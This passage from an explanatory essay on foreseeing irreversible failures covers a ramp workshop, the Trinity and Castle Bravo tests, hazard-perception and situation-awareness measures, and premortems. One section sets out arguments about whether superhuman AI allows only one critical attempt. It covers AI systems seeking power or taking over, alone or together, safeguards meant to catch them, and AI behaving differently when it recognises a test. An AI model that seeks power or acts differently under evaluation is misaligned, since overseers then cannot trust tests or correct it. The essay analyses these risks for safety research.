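For a descent of 0.5 m and a fall of 0.8 m, that is 1.26 m. But a solid ball that rolls without slipping puts two sevenths of its energy, about 29%, into spinning. Less is left for forward motion, and the distance becomes

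√(5/7) × 1.26 m ≈ 1.07 m.

The difference is about 20 cm, which is wider than most cups. One reader of the workshop report, who had studied physics at university, at first thought that the spin held less than about 5% of the energy and was too small to matter. The corrected figure still leaves out the flexing of the ramp. If flexing absorbed another 10% of the energy, the ball would land about 5 cm shorter still.

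The organiser estimates that about 5% to 15% of participants succeed, half of them basically by luck. One lucky participant dropped a factor of two in the calculation, and the mistake happened to suit that day's ramp. The best predictor of success was whether people used video to measure the ball's speed as it left the ramp. Only about four did, and roughly half of them succeeded. One group measured the speed, then averaged it with the speed from their energy calculation as a compromise between two members who disagreed, and missed.

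Measuring the exit speed helps because the rest of the problem is easy. A ball takes about 0.40 seconds to fall 0.8 m, so it lands at

exit speed × 0.40 s.

The measured speed already includes the effects of spin, flexing, friction and anything else on the ramp that nobody thought of. An error of 0.1 m per second moves the landing point by only 4 cm. Under the rule for testing, this test takes little effort and has a high *d*. It also requires people to doubt a calculation that looks complete. In the report's story, which draws on several real workshops, one character pokes the ramp, sees it bend, decides that this can't matter much and carries on with the equations. Another films the ball in flight to check that part too, and finds that it behaves as the textbook predicts.

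This evidence is informal. The organiser gave the success rates in a comment, apparently from memory. People who think of filming the ball may also be better at such problems anyway. One participant succeeded without video analysis. He asked to see the ball roll to the end of the ramp, noticed the flexing, and moved the cup closer by an amount that looked right to him.

Several readers also objected that rolling the ball down the whole ramp was close to cheating. The rules explicitly allow it, but they also discourage partial runs that cover more than about half of the course. One reader recalled the organiser agreeing that the task would be much harder without the ramp roll. The objection matters outside the workshop because in a real one-attempt problem, it may be impossible to rehearse the dangerous part.

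### Trinity and Castle Bravo

The first nuclear device was tested successfully in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity. According to *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021), virtually every aspect of the test was new. But the device's builders had already tried out the separate parts. Richard Korzekwa, another reader of the workshop report, says they also ran a full rehearsal with another material in place of the plutonium, to check that the explosives would compress it enough. This let them test the steps leading up to a nuclear explosion without causing one.

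The Trinity test could also count as a success over a wide range of explosion sizes. The physicist Enrico Fermi estimated the size by watching how the blast moved scraps of paper. His estimate of 10 kilotons of TNT was about 40% of the modern value, according to *Fermi at Trinity* (2021), but it was enough to declare the test a success. If the device had failed, the project could presumably have built another. The only outcome that would have ruled out a second attempt was a nuclear fire spreading through the atmosphere. Physicists had concluded from calculations that this could not happen, and no small-scale test could have settled the question.

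On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons, but the device produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The online Nuclear Weapon Archive gives the best guess before the test as 6 megatons and the expected range as 4 to 8, so the result was 2.5 times the best guess and almost twice the top of the range. The United States had already tested a hydrogen bomb successfully, but Bravo used a new kind of fuel.

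The usual explanation, which appears in popular histories and in Los Alamos's own internal documents, is that the designers' mental model left out a reaction. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers supposedly expected only the lighter one, lithium-6, to produce tritium, which feeds the fusion. But fast neutrons can also make tritium from lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the bomb.

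Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. The two Los Alamos scientists report that lithium-7 contributes only a minor part of the yield in modern calculations of the test. At their request, colleagues at the rival laboratory, Livermore, checked this with separate computer codes and got similar results. The designers did know little about lithium-7. Fast neutrons can make tritium from it, and a figure published on the day of the test for how readily this happens was less than a sixth of Los Alamos's estimate that July. But this gap does not seem to have caused the surprise. Bates and Chadwick suggest the fault may have been in how the designers' calculations treated materials under extreme conditions, and they think nobody may ever know for certain.

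Every model leaves things out, so people who look back at a failure can usually find something missing from the model. They still have to show that the omission caused the failure. For anyone planning such a test, the predicted range of 4 to 8 megatons was arguably a more important mistake than the omission. If the planners had allowed for an explosion well above that range, they could have kept people further away without knowing what their model lacked.

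### Does advanced AI allow only one critical attempt?

Some researchers argue that humanity will get only one attempt at building AI systems much more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, has made this argument for years. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, did not call the technical problems impossible, given a century to solve them. He thought they would be lethal because people would have to rely on early, clumsy methods the first time it mattered. He and his colleague Nate Soares explain the reasoning in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has five steps:

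1. At some point, developers will build an AI system, or a group of them, that could kill everyone if it tried.
2. From then on, people are safe only if the system does not try. Making sure that an AI system has suitable aims is called alignment.
3. If it does try, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.
4. Before that point, developers can test only systems that could not succeed, and a system that reasons correctly will know that it could not.
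5. Developers must therefore depend on a theory of how behaviour changes once a system can succeed, and they have no theory good enough.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build such a system with anything like present methods. In terms of the rule for testing, they claim that *L* is enormous and *d* is small, so the right choice is to stop.

They compare the fourth step to making a colleague the pretend dictator of a town to find out whether he would be safe as dictator of a country. People in the town are watching him and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army. Researchers could trick an AI system into believing it has real power, but a system that falls for the trick is less capable than the one they are worried about, and pretend weapons differ from real ones.

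Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), adds examples from engineering. The Mars Observer probe, launched in 1992, lost contact with Earth three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that a valve leaked small amounts of fuel and oxidiser during eleven months of weightless flight, and that the vapours exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on the ground could reproduce eleven months of weightlessness.

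Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976, could receive new software by radio, so its engineers could correct some mistakes after launch. In 1982 they sent an update to improve how the lander managed its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, which cut off the radio link the engineers needed to correct the mistake. They never regained contact.

#### The replies

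Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, points out in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) that anybody who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical attempt, since they could not learn from the mistake if it held poison. Nobody worries, because poison is so unlikely. The first three steps of the argument therefore do not show that the danger is large. That depends on the last two steps, which concern how little developers can learn beforehand. Carlsmith also notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, usually by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough.

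He also questions the first step. If the rest of the world stays strong enough to resist each AI system, developers might never create one that could overpower humanity alone. He distinguishes four situations in which AI systems could take over.

| Who would have to seek power | How hard it is to avoid this situation, according to Carlsmith |
|---|---|
| One system, acting alone | Avoidable, and worth working to avoid |
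| Several systems, acting together | Harder, because people will probably need some AI systems to restrain others |
| Several systems, within a short time but without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them does not help |
| Several systems, over a long time and without coordinating | Easier than the short version, because people have time to notice and respond |

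Others reply that failures will give warning. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) argues that developers who cannot solve alignment can still put safeguards in place, test them, and use them to catch and fix a system with bad aims. It compares these safeguards to the bumpers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter.

Yudkowsky answers that a single failure of safeguards like these can also be irrecoverable, as it was with Viking. He says the same of plans to have several AI systems police one another. He also argues that gradual progress does not remove the problem. His example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications along the German border. In 1940 French soldiers could lose a skirmish and learn from it, but France had only one chance to stop the invasion. The German army came through the Ardennes forest. French commanders had expected the forest to delay it for at least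 three days, and some war games had suggested that the Germans could cross. A comment on Boaz Barak's *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) makes the same point about AI. However smoothly systems improve, people still have to apply what they learned from survivable failures to ones that nobody would survive.

The replies to the 2026 essay narrowed the disagreement. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, accepted in a comment that there will be critical attempts. In his view, each new level of capability brings some chance of a catastrophe, and work with weaker systems can reduce that chance substantially. Such work includes research on controlling AI systems, strengthening the world's defences, and using the weaker systems themselves as researchers. How much it helps depends partly on how long people have with the weaker systems and how closely these resemble the stronger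 ones. With invented numbers, five levels with a 10% chance of catastrophe at each would leave a

0.90⁵ ≈ 59%

chance of getting through them all. If preparation cut the risk to 2% per level, the chance would be about 90%.

Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher in the field, wrote that both sides agree people can learn something from weaker systems, but disagree about how much of it will still hold for stronger ones. Greenblatt thought the essay's arguments could not settle that. This seems right, because neither the failure of Mars Observer nor the success of the Moon landing shows how much will still hold for AI, and Marks's reply doesn't show it either.

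Another small calculation shows how much depends on the missing figure. Suppose that, before any testing, a very powerful system has a 50% chance of dangerous aims. If tests on weaker systems would reveal such aims nine times out of ten, clean results leave a risk of

(0.5 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 9%.

If the tests would reveal them only three times out of ten, the remaining risk is 41%, and even the 9% would be far too high for a chemical plant. The ramp workshop is somewhat encouraging because it shows how a well-chosen partial test can replace a missing theory. But a metal ball rolls the same way whether or not the cup is in place, while an AI system may behave differently when it recognises a test, which is a reason to expect a lower *d* than engineers are used to.

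## How the ability to foresee failure is measured

A manager deciding whether to listen to an operator's warnings needs to know how often they come true, and how often something goes wrong without a warning from the operator. Much the same is true of a pressure test, which is worth paying for only if somebody knows how often it finds a bad weld.

To measure how well people foresee failure, researchers need an outcome to compare each prediction with, enough cases to rule out luck, and a score that people cannot raise just by predicting failure more often. These requirements are hard to meet when mistakes are irreversible, because a crew that heeds a warning and stops may never find out whether the warning was right, and disasters are too rare to supply many cases. Researchers therefore mostly use simulators, videos and imagined future scenarios. They then have to show that people who score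 well also do better when the danger is real.

### Hits, false alarms and probabilities

A warning that comes true is a hit, a failure that nobody warned about is a miss, and a warning about something harmless is a false alarm. Suppose a plant starts its pumps 1,000 times and 20 of the starts are dangerous. One operator warns before 30 starts, and another, a pessimist, warns before all 1,000.

| Operator | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Share of warnings that were right |
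|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 15 | 5 | 15 | 50% |
| Pessimist | 20 | 0 | 980 | 2% |

Counting only hits would rank the pessimist first. Which operator is more useful depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the selective operator's errors add up to 5 × 100 + 15 = 515 units of harm and the pessimist's to 980. If a miss does more than 193 times as much harm, as it easily could when the mistake is irreversible, the pessimist is more useful. But the pessimist has not foreseen anything, because the warning is the same whether or not the pump is about to fail.

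When people state probabilities, researchers can check their calibration, as they did with the odds people gave on causes of death. A common measure is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If an operator gives a pump an 80% chance of tripping, the score for that prediction is

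(0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the pump trips, and

(0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

Suppose one of ten starts ends in a trip. Someone who puts the chance of a trip at 90% every time scores 0.73, so constant pessimism leads to a poor score. Someone who says 10% every time scores 0.09 and is perfectly calibrated, but can't tell which start will end in a trip. Someone who says 60% before that start and 5% before each of the others scores about 0.02.

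The Brier score works badly for rare disasters. NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it, more realistically, at 1 in 100. After 24 safe flights, the managers would have had the better score because their figure was closer to zero. The loss of Challenger on the next flight would have put the engineers ahead, but only slightly, with 0.0393 against the managers' 0.0400 (lower is better).

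### Stopping the simulator

Situation awareness roughly means knowing what is going on. The American engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Projection is the level closest to mental simulation. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley tested the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which questions operators in the middle of a task. While the operator works in a simulator, the simulation stops without warning, the screens go blank, and the operator answers questions about the present situation and what will happen next.

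*Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* describes a version of the technique for air traffic controllers, which always begins by asking the controller to mark every aircraft on a map of the sector. The simulator's record provides the correct answers, but it ends when the simulation stops. For questions about the future, an experienced observer therefore judges what a person with perfect knowledge would expect. For these questions, which matter most for foresight, this version compares the controller's prediction with another person's rather than with an actual event.

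Operators' ratings of their own awareness are easier to collect than test results, but they seem to reflect how confident and how busy people feel. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a summary of 14 earlier reviews, reports that most studies found no significant correlation between the most popular self-rating and tests with checkable answers. People who overrate their understanding of a zip would presumably overrate their understanding of a control room too.

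Blanking the screens also keeps operators from looking up the answers. In a rival method called SPAM, the screens stay on, operators may put off a question until they have time for it, and their scores partly reflect how busy they are.

Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as the best current practice. Across 152 studies, it detected differences that the researchers expected, such as those between experts and novices, 85.5% of the time. In the 64 studies that used the method as intended, the figure was 94%, compared with 64% for SPAM. There is much less evidence that SAGAT gives consistent results. In one study of nursing students, its internal consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. Reviewers also disagree about whether the interruptions disturb the operator. Endsley's first two studies suggested that they do not, and none of 11 studies in one later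 review found any harm to performance, but other reviewers call the method intrusive. It is also hard to use outside a simulator, because the researcher has to freeze the task, which is impossible in a real aircraft.

### Does awareness predict performance?

In a 2019 review, Endsley reported an average correlation of 0.46 between SAGAT scores and performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues objected in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020) that she had averaged only the results that were statistically significant or nearly so. Her reason for excluding the others was that not all awareness is relevant to every measure of performance, which is true, but researchers need to decide what is relevant before they see the results.

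Bakdash and colleagues re-examined 38 of the papers, which used SAGAT, SPAM or questions at the end of a trial, and found 241 correlations. Endsley's rule had excluded about half of them. Including them all lowered the average correlation from 0.46 to 0.29.

Endsley had also given a paper full marks for prediction if at least one of its results was significant. A typical paper tested 24 people and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of that size has a 41% chance of finding any one result significant, so the chance of at least one in three is

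1 − 0.59³ ≈ 0.79.

About four in five papers would therefore get the highest score for a fairly modest relationship. According to Bakdash and colleagues, Endsley used the same rule to judge whether SAGAT detects expected differences, which is a reason to be wary of high percentages like those above.

A larger analysis, Bakdash (2021), combined 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers, using ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, which would account for about 7% of the variation in performance. Individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, so awareness may not help in some tasks. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which draws on 87 studies, also reports a moderate positive link.

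Some of this weakness is to be expected, because a pilot may foresee trouble but lack the skill or time to avoid it, or may avoid trouble by luck without foreseeing it. The averages also cover awareness in general, so they do not show how well the answers about the future alone would predict performance.

### Hazards on the road

Foresight is easier to study in driving than in nuclear power or spaceflight, because millions of people face similar dangers on the road every day and there are enough accidents to count. Several countries make new drivers take a hazard perception test, in which they watch traffic filmed from a moving car and show that they can anticipate dangers. TRL's *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips* gives the reasons for introducing the test in Great Britain: examiners can measure the skill objectively, it grows with experience, people can learn it, and drivers who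 have more of it are less likely to crash.

*Cognitive predictors of hazard perception in young provisional drivers* (Goodhew, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) used a version of the hazard perception test from the University of Queensland. Drivers watched 30 videos and clicked on any road user who was likely to force the camera car to brake or swerve. Most people spot nearly all of these conflicts eventually, so the score is the average time they take. The researchers scored each miss as a very slow time. They also had the drivers click on simple shapes, to distinguish slow anticipation from slow clicking. Among 147 drivers aged 17 to 27, laboratory tests of attention and working memory did not predict how quickly they spotted hazards. Drivers who reported more everyday lapses, such as forgotten appointments, were slower.

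A timed click does not show why the driver clicked. Raftery and Wundersitz (2026), in *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*, point out that the driver may be reacting to something else in the scene. A cautious driver may also click at a slight risk that a bolder driver sees but does not yet click on, so the time depends partly on how much danger a driver will accept. Someone who clicks constantly will catch every hazard, so test designers can flag drivers who click far more than usual or accept only one click per video.

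The official British test awards points only for clicks made between the first sign of the hazard and the moment it is too late to avoid it. A click in the earliest fifth of this window earns five points, and a click in the last fifth earns one. In principle, a very alert driver could click before the window opens and get no points. The studies that have looked for this problem found that it did not affect the results.

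In the other main version, the driver has to predict the hazard. The video stops just as the hazard begins to appear, the screen goes black, and the driver answers the question "What happens next?" If a car is waiting in a side road with its front wheels starting to turn, the right answer is that it will pull out. The driver has to name the event, so a general sense of danger earns no points. The video must stop late enough for the answer to be knowable, but before it is obvious to everyone. When researchers left the last image on display instead of a black screen, experienced drivers did no better than novices, perhaps because everyone then had time to search the image for clues.

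Researchers often validate such tests by checking that experienced drivers score higher than novices. Wu, Sun and Gu (2021), in *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, did this with 54 novices, 47 experienced drivers and 36 videos. Two studies that directly compared the perception and prediction versions disagree. In one, which used videos from Spain, China and the UK, only the prediction version distinguished experienced drivers from novices. In the other, Crundall, van Loon and colleagues (2021), in *A novel driving assessment combining hazard perception, hazard prediction and theory questions*, showed computer-animated hazards to 60 learners and 60 experienced drivers, and both versions distinguished the groups. But this check is indirect, because experienced drivers differ from novices in many ways. Checking whether scores are related to drivers' crashes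 is more convincing.

### Test scores and later crashes

The best evidence comes from New South Wales, Australia. In *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test* (2011), Boufous, Ivers and colleagues studied 20,822 drivers aged 17 to 24 in their first year on a provisional licence. They linked the drivers' test records to crashes reported to the police in the 12 months after the test. After adjusting for differences in background, learning experience and behaviour, they found that drivers who had failed the hazard perception test at least twice before passing were 1.83 times as likely to crash as those who had passed first time (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 2.63).

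The increase was concentrated in some groups. Men who had failed at least twice had 2.5 times the risk, while women showed no increase. Boufous and colleagues estimated 5.53 times the risk in rural and remote areas, but the interval ran from 1.63 to 18.71, so the increase could be modest or very large. The number of failures is also a crude measure of foresight, since someone may fail twice because they read the instructions badly or like taking risks. A single failure did not clearly identify unsafe drivers.

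Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, found a smaller effect in Queensland. Drivers who scored below a pass mark were 25% more likely (interval 6% to 48%) to crash in the following year, after allowing for age, sex and how much they drove. They were also 17% more likely to have crashed before the test. The researchers chose the pass mark that best separated drivers with and without crashes in their data, which tends to make a test look slightly better than it is. The drivers reported their own scores and crashes.

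The other studies vary widely:

- In a British survey by Wells and colleagues, with about 10,000 replies six months after the driving test, new drivers who had taken the hazard test reported 3% fewer relevant crashes in their first year than those who had qualified before it existed. Among those who took it, the highest scorers had 4.5% fewer than the lowest.
- In a sample of 271 drivers aged 65 and over, Horswill and Wood found that those who took longer than 6.68 seconds on average to respond to hazards were 2.32 times as likely to report a crash.
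- Thomas and colleagues, who were evaluating a training course in California, found no correlation between young drivers' scores and the crashes police recorded over the next year.

Raftery and Wundersitz consider the New South Wales figures the best estimate, because both the test results and the crashes come from official records. They also explain that crashes are a poor measure of foresight, because some happen to drivers who could not have prevented them, such as those hit from behind, and crashes that a driver foresees and avoids are never recorded. A weak link between test results and crashes may therefore understate how much foresight helps.

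A risk 1.83 times as high is still too low to predict which drivers will crash. Suppose 500 of 10,000 new drivers fail the test at least twice, and 5% of the others crash within a year. At 1.83 times that rate, about 46 of the 500 will crash, as will 475 of the other 9,500. An insurer who predicted a crash for everyone who failed at least twice would have 46 hits, 454 false alarms and 475 misses. The test is more useful for keeping weaker drivers under supervision a little longer, which licensing systems do by making people who fail retake it.

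### Scoring imagined futures

In driving-video tests, the hazard is already in the video, and people only have to predict the next few seconds. People who plan for the distant future must think of the dangers themselves. Anticipatory thinking means deliberately exploring many possible futures to prepare for them, rather than predicting the most likely one. Geden and colleagues (2019) developed the anticipatory thinking assessment as a general test of this ability.

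In one study, 210 people recruited online had ten minutes on each of two topics to write down as many pairs as they could of an uncertain event and its impact. The topics were how smart home technology would affect older adults in ten years, and how much leisure time people would have in ten years and how they would use it. For a practice topic, feeding the world in 2030, one pair was a large war (the event) and the loss of farmland to modern weapons (the impact). Participants were asked for creative and unique answers, and they produced about 24 pairs per topic.

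Three trained raters marked the answers from 1 to 5 for uniqueness, specificity (how much detail they gave) and remoteness (how creatively they linked an event to its impact). Each person's mark was the average for their two best answers, so that also listing ordinary possibilities would not lower it. A fourth measure, diversity, counted how many categories the answers covered, such as health, law or the economy.

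The raters agreed well, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.93. The four measures together had an internal consistency of 0.75. Uniqueness, specificity and remoteness correlated with one another at 0.88 or more, so they may reflect a single judgement of how impressive an answer is. Total scores correlated at 0.53 with tests of divergent thinking, such as naming unusual uses for an object, and at 0.39 with a short test of verbal reasoning, although a software error had removed the time limit from the verbal test. The scores were almost unrelated to loneliness and well-being, as the researchers had hoped. They were also unrelated to mindfulness, enjoyment of hard thinking and dislike of ambiguity, although the researchers had expected a relationship with these traits.

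These results show that the assessment measures something fairly consistent that resembles creativity. Nobody checked whether the imagined events occurred, so the results don't show that high scorers foresee more of what goes wrong. In a hazard analysis of the tank, "somebody leaves the vent shut" would score low for uniqueness because everyone would think of it, while a meteorite in the vent pipe would score much higher despite being far less likely. The hospital teams' lists of possible failures could at least be compared with incident reports, and capture-recapture can estimate how many failures two teams have missed.

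The ten years end around 2029. Researchers could then list the important changes in smart homes and leisure and check whether the high scorers had mentioned more of them. It would be unfair to require that most of the imagined events come true, since anticipatory thinking is meant to include unlikely ones.

| Measure | What it scores | Compared with what | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
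| Brier score | Stated probabilities | Whether the event happened | Whether people would have thought of the event without being asked |
| SAGAT | Answers about the present and near future | The simulator's record or an expert's judgement | Dangers that the questions leave out |
| Timed hazard test | How early a driver clicks | A window or starting point that experts set | What the driver expected to happen |
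| "What happens next?" test | The event a driver names | What happens in the rest of the video | Whether the driver would act in time |
| Anticipatory thinking assessment | Originality, detail and range of ideas | Raters' opinions | Whether the events occur, and how likely they are |

None of these measures tests whether people stop when they should. The nuclear crews who missed an instruction did more than predict that isolating the building would be wrong. They noticed without a prompt, and they acted on it. A simulator could test the whole sequence by letting operators approach many hard-to-reverse steps, only some of them dangerous, and recording whether they stop and what they say will happen if they go on. The simulator could then carry out the step anyway, which would settle whether each stop was a hit or a false alarm. (Benchmarks for AI agents raise the same question of how to score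 an agent that refuses to go on.)

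## Whether foresight can be taught

Experienced drivers tend to do better than new ones on hazard tests, but that does not show that a course could teach new drivers the same skill. To find out, researchers have to compare people who took the course with similar people who did not. The test should also include faults the course did not cover, because operators may improve only on the faults they studied, and irreversible mistakes often follow unfamiliar ones.

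### Assuming that the plan has failed

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes how to run a premortem. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes, everyone independently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves for fear of giving offence. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. Afterwards, the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

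One of Klein's examples is a project to give military planners new software for air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting said in the premortem that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. Here the premortem got people to share what they already knew, which is useful but different from thinking of a danger that nobody in the room had considered.

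Klein wrote that imagining an outcome has already happened makes people 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons" for it. He cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to the online guide *The premortem*, people in the experiment gave about 30% more reasons, but the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. The experiment therefore doesn't support the word "correctly", although the figure is still widely quoted.

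The experiment also showed that describing the outcome as certain produced the extra reasons. People then gave longer explanations and drew more on specific episodes. Whether the outcome was in the past or the future mattered less. So the leader of a premortem should probably say "the project has failed" rather than "the project might fail", and need not worry much about describing the future date.

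### What premortems improve

Most experiments on premortems have measured confidence. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five procedures. *The premortem* reports that imagining the plan had failed lowered confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

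In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who evaluated a university's plan to give everyone five days to change their email password after a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had succeeded were no less confident afterwards than students who did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ measurably, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a difference.

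Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident, and nobody knows how likely these plans were to succeed. For example, if a premortem lowers someone's estimate of success from 80% to 60%, their average Brier score improves from 0.34 to 0.26 when such plans succeed half the time, but worsens from 0.10 to 0.18 when they succeed 90% of the time.

A better test is whether premortems find real dangers. David Gallop and colleagues ran such a test in 2016 with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to give a proximity fuse, which sets off a torpedo near its target, to a torpedo that had only a contact fuse. Some teams brainstormed and others ran a premortem, and a panel of senior academics scored the results. *The premortem* reports that the premortem teams found more risks that were both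 creative and plausible, and made more effective changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check for rare, severe risks that the original planners had missed. The premortem teams found more of these too. This is the strongest evidence that premortems find real dangers, although the study had at most 25 teams.

Few trials go on to carry out the plan. *Premortem light* (2016) reports one that did, with 48 members of a university's military officer training programme. Small teams completed six unfamiliar field challenges, three with a short premortem and three with their usual way of checking a plan. With the premortem they made fewer errors and were less likely to fixate on one approach, and the course took no longer overall. A later account, apparently of the same trial, gives 52 cadets and counts the errors as fouls.

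The same research group compared the premortem with a simpler exercise in which people imagine the worst case. When 72 people each evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons for failure and of solutions, although the kinds of reason differed. In a further experiment with 82 people and a complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. Both exercises make people picture failure, and most of the benefit may well come from that, with the exact wording mattering little.

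Figures from real projects are harder to interpret, though they look impressive. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), by a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, reviews 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site. Each premortem identified 32 risks on average, in about three hours. Of the 425 risks later entered in the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from the premortems and the rest from a later activity-by-activity review of each project.

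The premortem came first, however, so it got the credit for every risk that both methods would have found. Suppose that a project has 100 risks and that each method, working independently, finds 65% of them. The first method finds 65. The second also finds 65, but only about 23 of those are new. The first method's share of the register is then

65 / (65 + 23) ≈ 74%,

which is the figure in the report, even though the two methods are equally good. The later reviewers also had the advantage of knowing more about the project. EFCOG itself accepts that a premortem will not catch everything and recommends following it with the other review.

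### Finding reasons and acting on them

Identifying dangers doesn't help a team avoid them unless it then changes what it does. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams, with 68 members, through a year-long project to build a computer game. In their premortems, the teams found an average of 17.8 reasons why the project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent this. One of the main reasons was that the games were too complex, with too many levels or branching storylines, yet few teams scaled back their designs.

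Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, report a similar gap. In three experiments and a pilot, 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves a health goal or solved anagrams. Some did a premortem, in which they imagined doing badly and gave reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine anything. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but it did not make people more likely to try to improve their results, for example by doing more research or changing a prediction.

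The premortem also made people more likely to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, than their own skill or effort. Gandhi and colleagues regard this as a bias that the exercise makes worse. Blaming outside causes seems partly accurate for a basketball prediction, since the person making it cannot affect the game. People can also sometimes guard against an outside cause. For example, an operator cannot prevent a frost from blocking a vent, but can check the vent before filling the tank. A team might stop at "bad weather" and never ask what it could have done, so the leader might ask for a precaution against each outside cause.

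### Letting an AI system start the list

The closest thing to a trial of an AI-assisted premortem is an experiment from September 2026. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, to think about what could go wrong with AI companions. The users worked in 11 teams on an exercise called the futures wheel, in which a team writes down the immediate consequences of something, then what would follow from each of those, and then repeats the step for the new consequences.

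The researchers randomly gave each team one of two starting lists of equal length. Five teams received risks that AI practitioners had thought of in workshops. The other six received risks from a network of AI agents. Each agent played someone with an interest in the chatbot, such as a parent or a pharmacist, and passed ideas to its neighbours. The table shows the average number of risks each team then listed.

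| Layer of consequences | Practitioners' starting list | AI agents' starting list |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| All | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The whole difference is in the later layers, the part of a chain of causes that people tend not to reach when they simulate it in their heads. But these are only counts, and nobody checked whether the additional risks were likely or serious. With 11 teams, one or two talkative ones could also account for much of the gap. Every team started with some kind of list, so the experiment does not show whether a team does better with a list than without one.

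In an earlier part of the study, Zhou and colleagues compared AI-generated risks with 244 that practitioners had listed, and found a match for only 108. A team that relied on the AI list alone would have missed the other 136. The AI list seems more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement for the practitioners' own list.

*Farsight* (2024) tested whether people get better at foreseeing harms themselves or just come to depend on the tool. The 42 participants all write prompts for AI applications. They first spent ten minutes listing, without help, how an AI email summariser could harm somebody. They then did the same for a program that detects abusive text, this time with help. A third of them used Farsight, an AI tool that suggests possible harms, a third used a simpler version, and a third used a written guide. Finally, they worked without help again, on a program that summarises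 articles.

People who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms on the last task than on the first, and users of the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The group with the written guide did not improve. So some of the benefit remained after people stopped using the tool, but the last task closely resembled the first and came soon after the training. Average ratings of how likely and how severe the harms were did not change, but the raters hardly agreed with one another, so we can conclude little from this.

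An AI system may also be bad at identifying which parts of its own advice are shaky. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, had AI models name, in advance, the factual questions on which their own repeated forecasts would disagree. Before one college basketball game, a model suggested that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed over matters such as whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Across 59 games and 15 other events, the questions named in advance matched the real disagreements less often than a random shuffle would have. A disagreement between forecasts is not the same as a danger, but a team that wants an AI system to find the weak points in a plan would do better to have it work through the plan several times and compare the results than to ask it at the start what the weak points will be.

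### Practising on hazards

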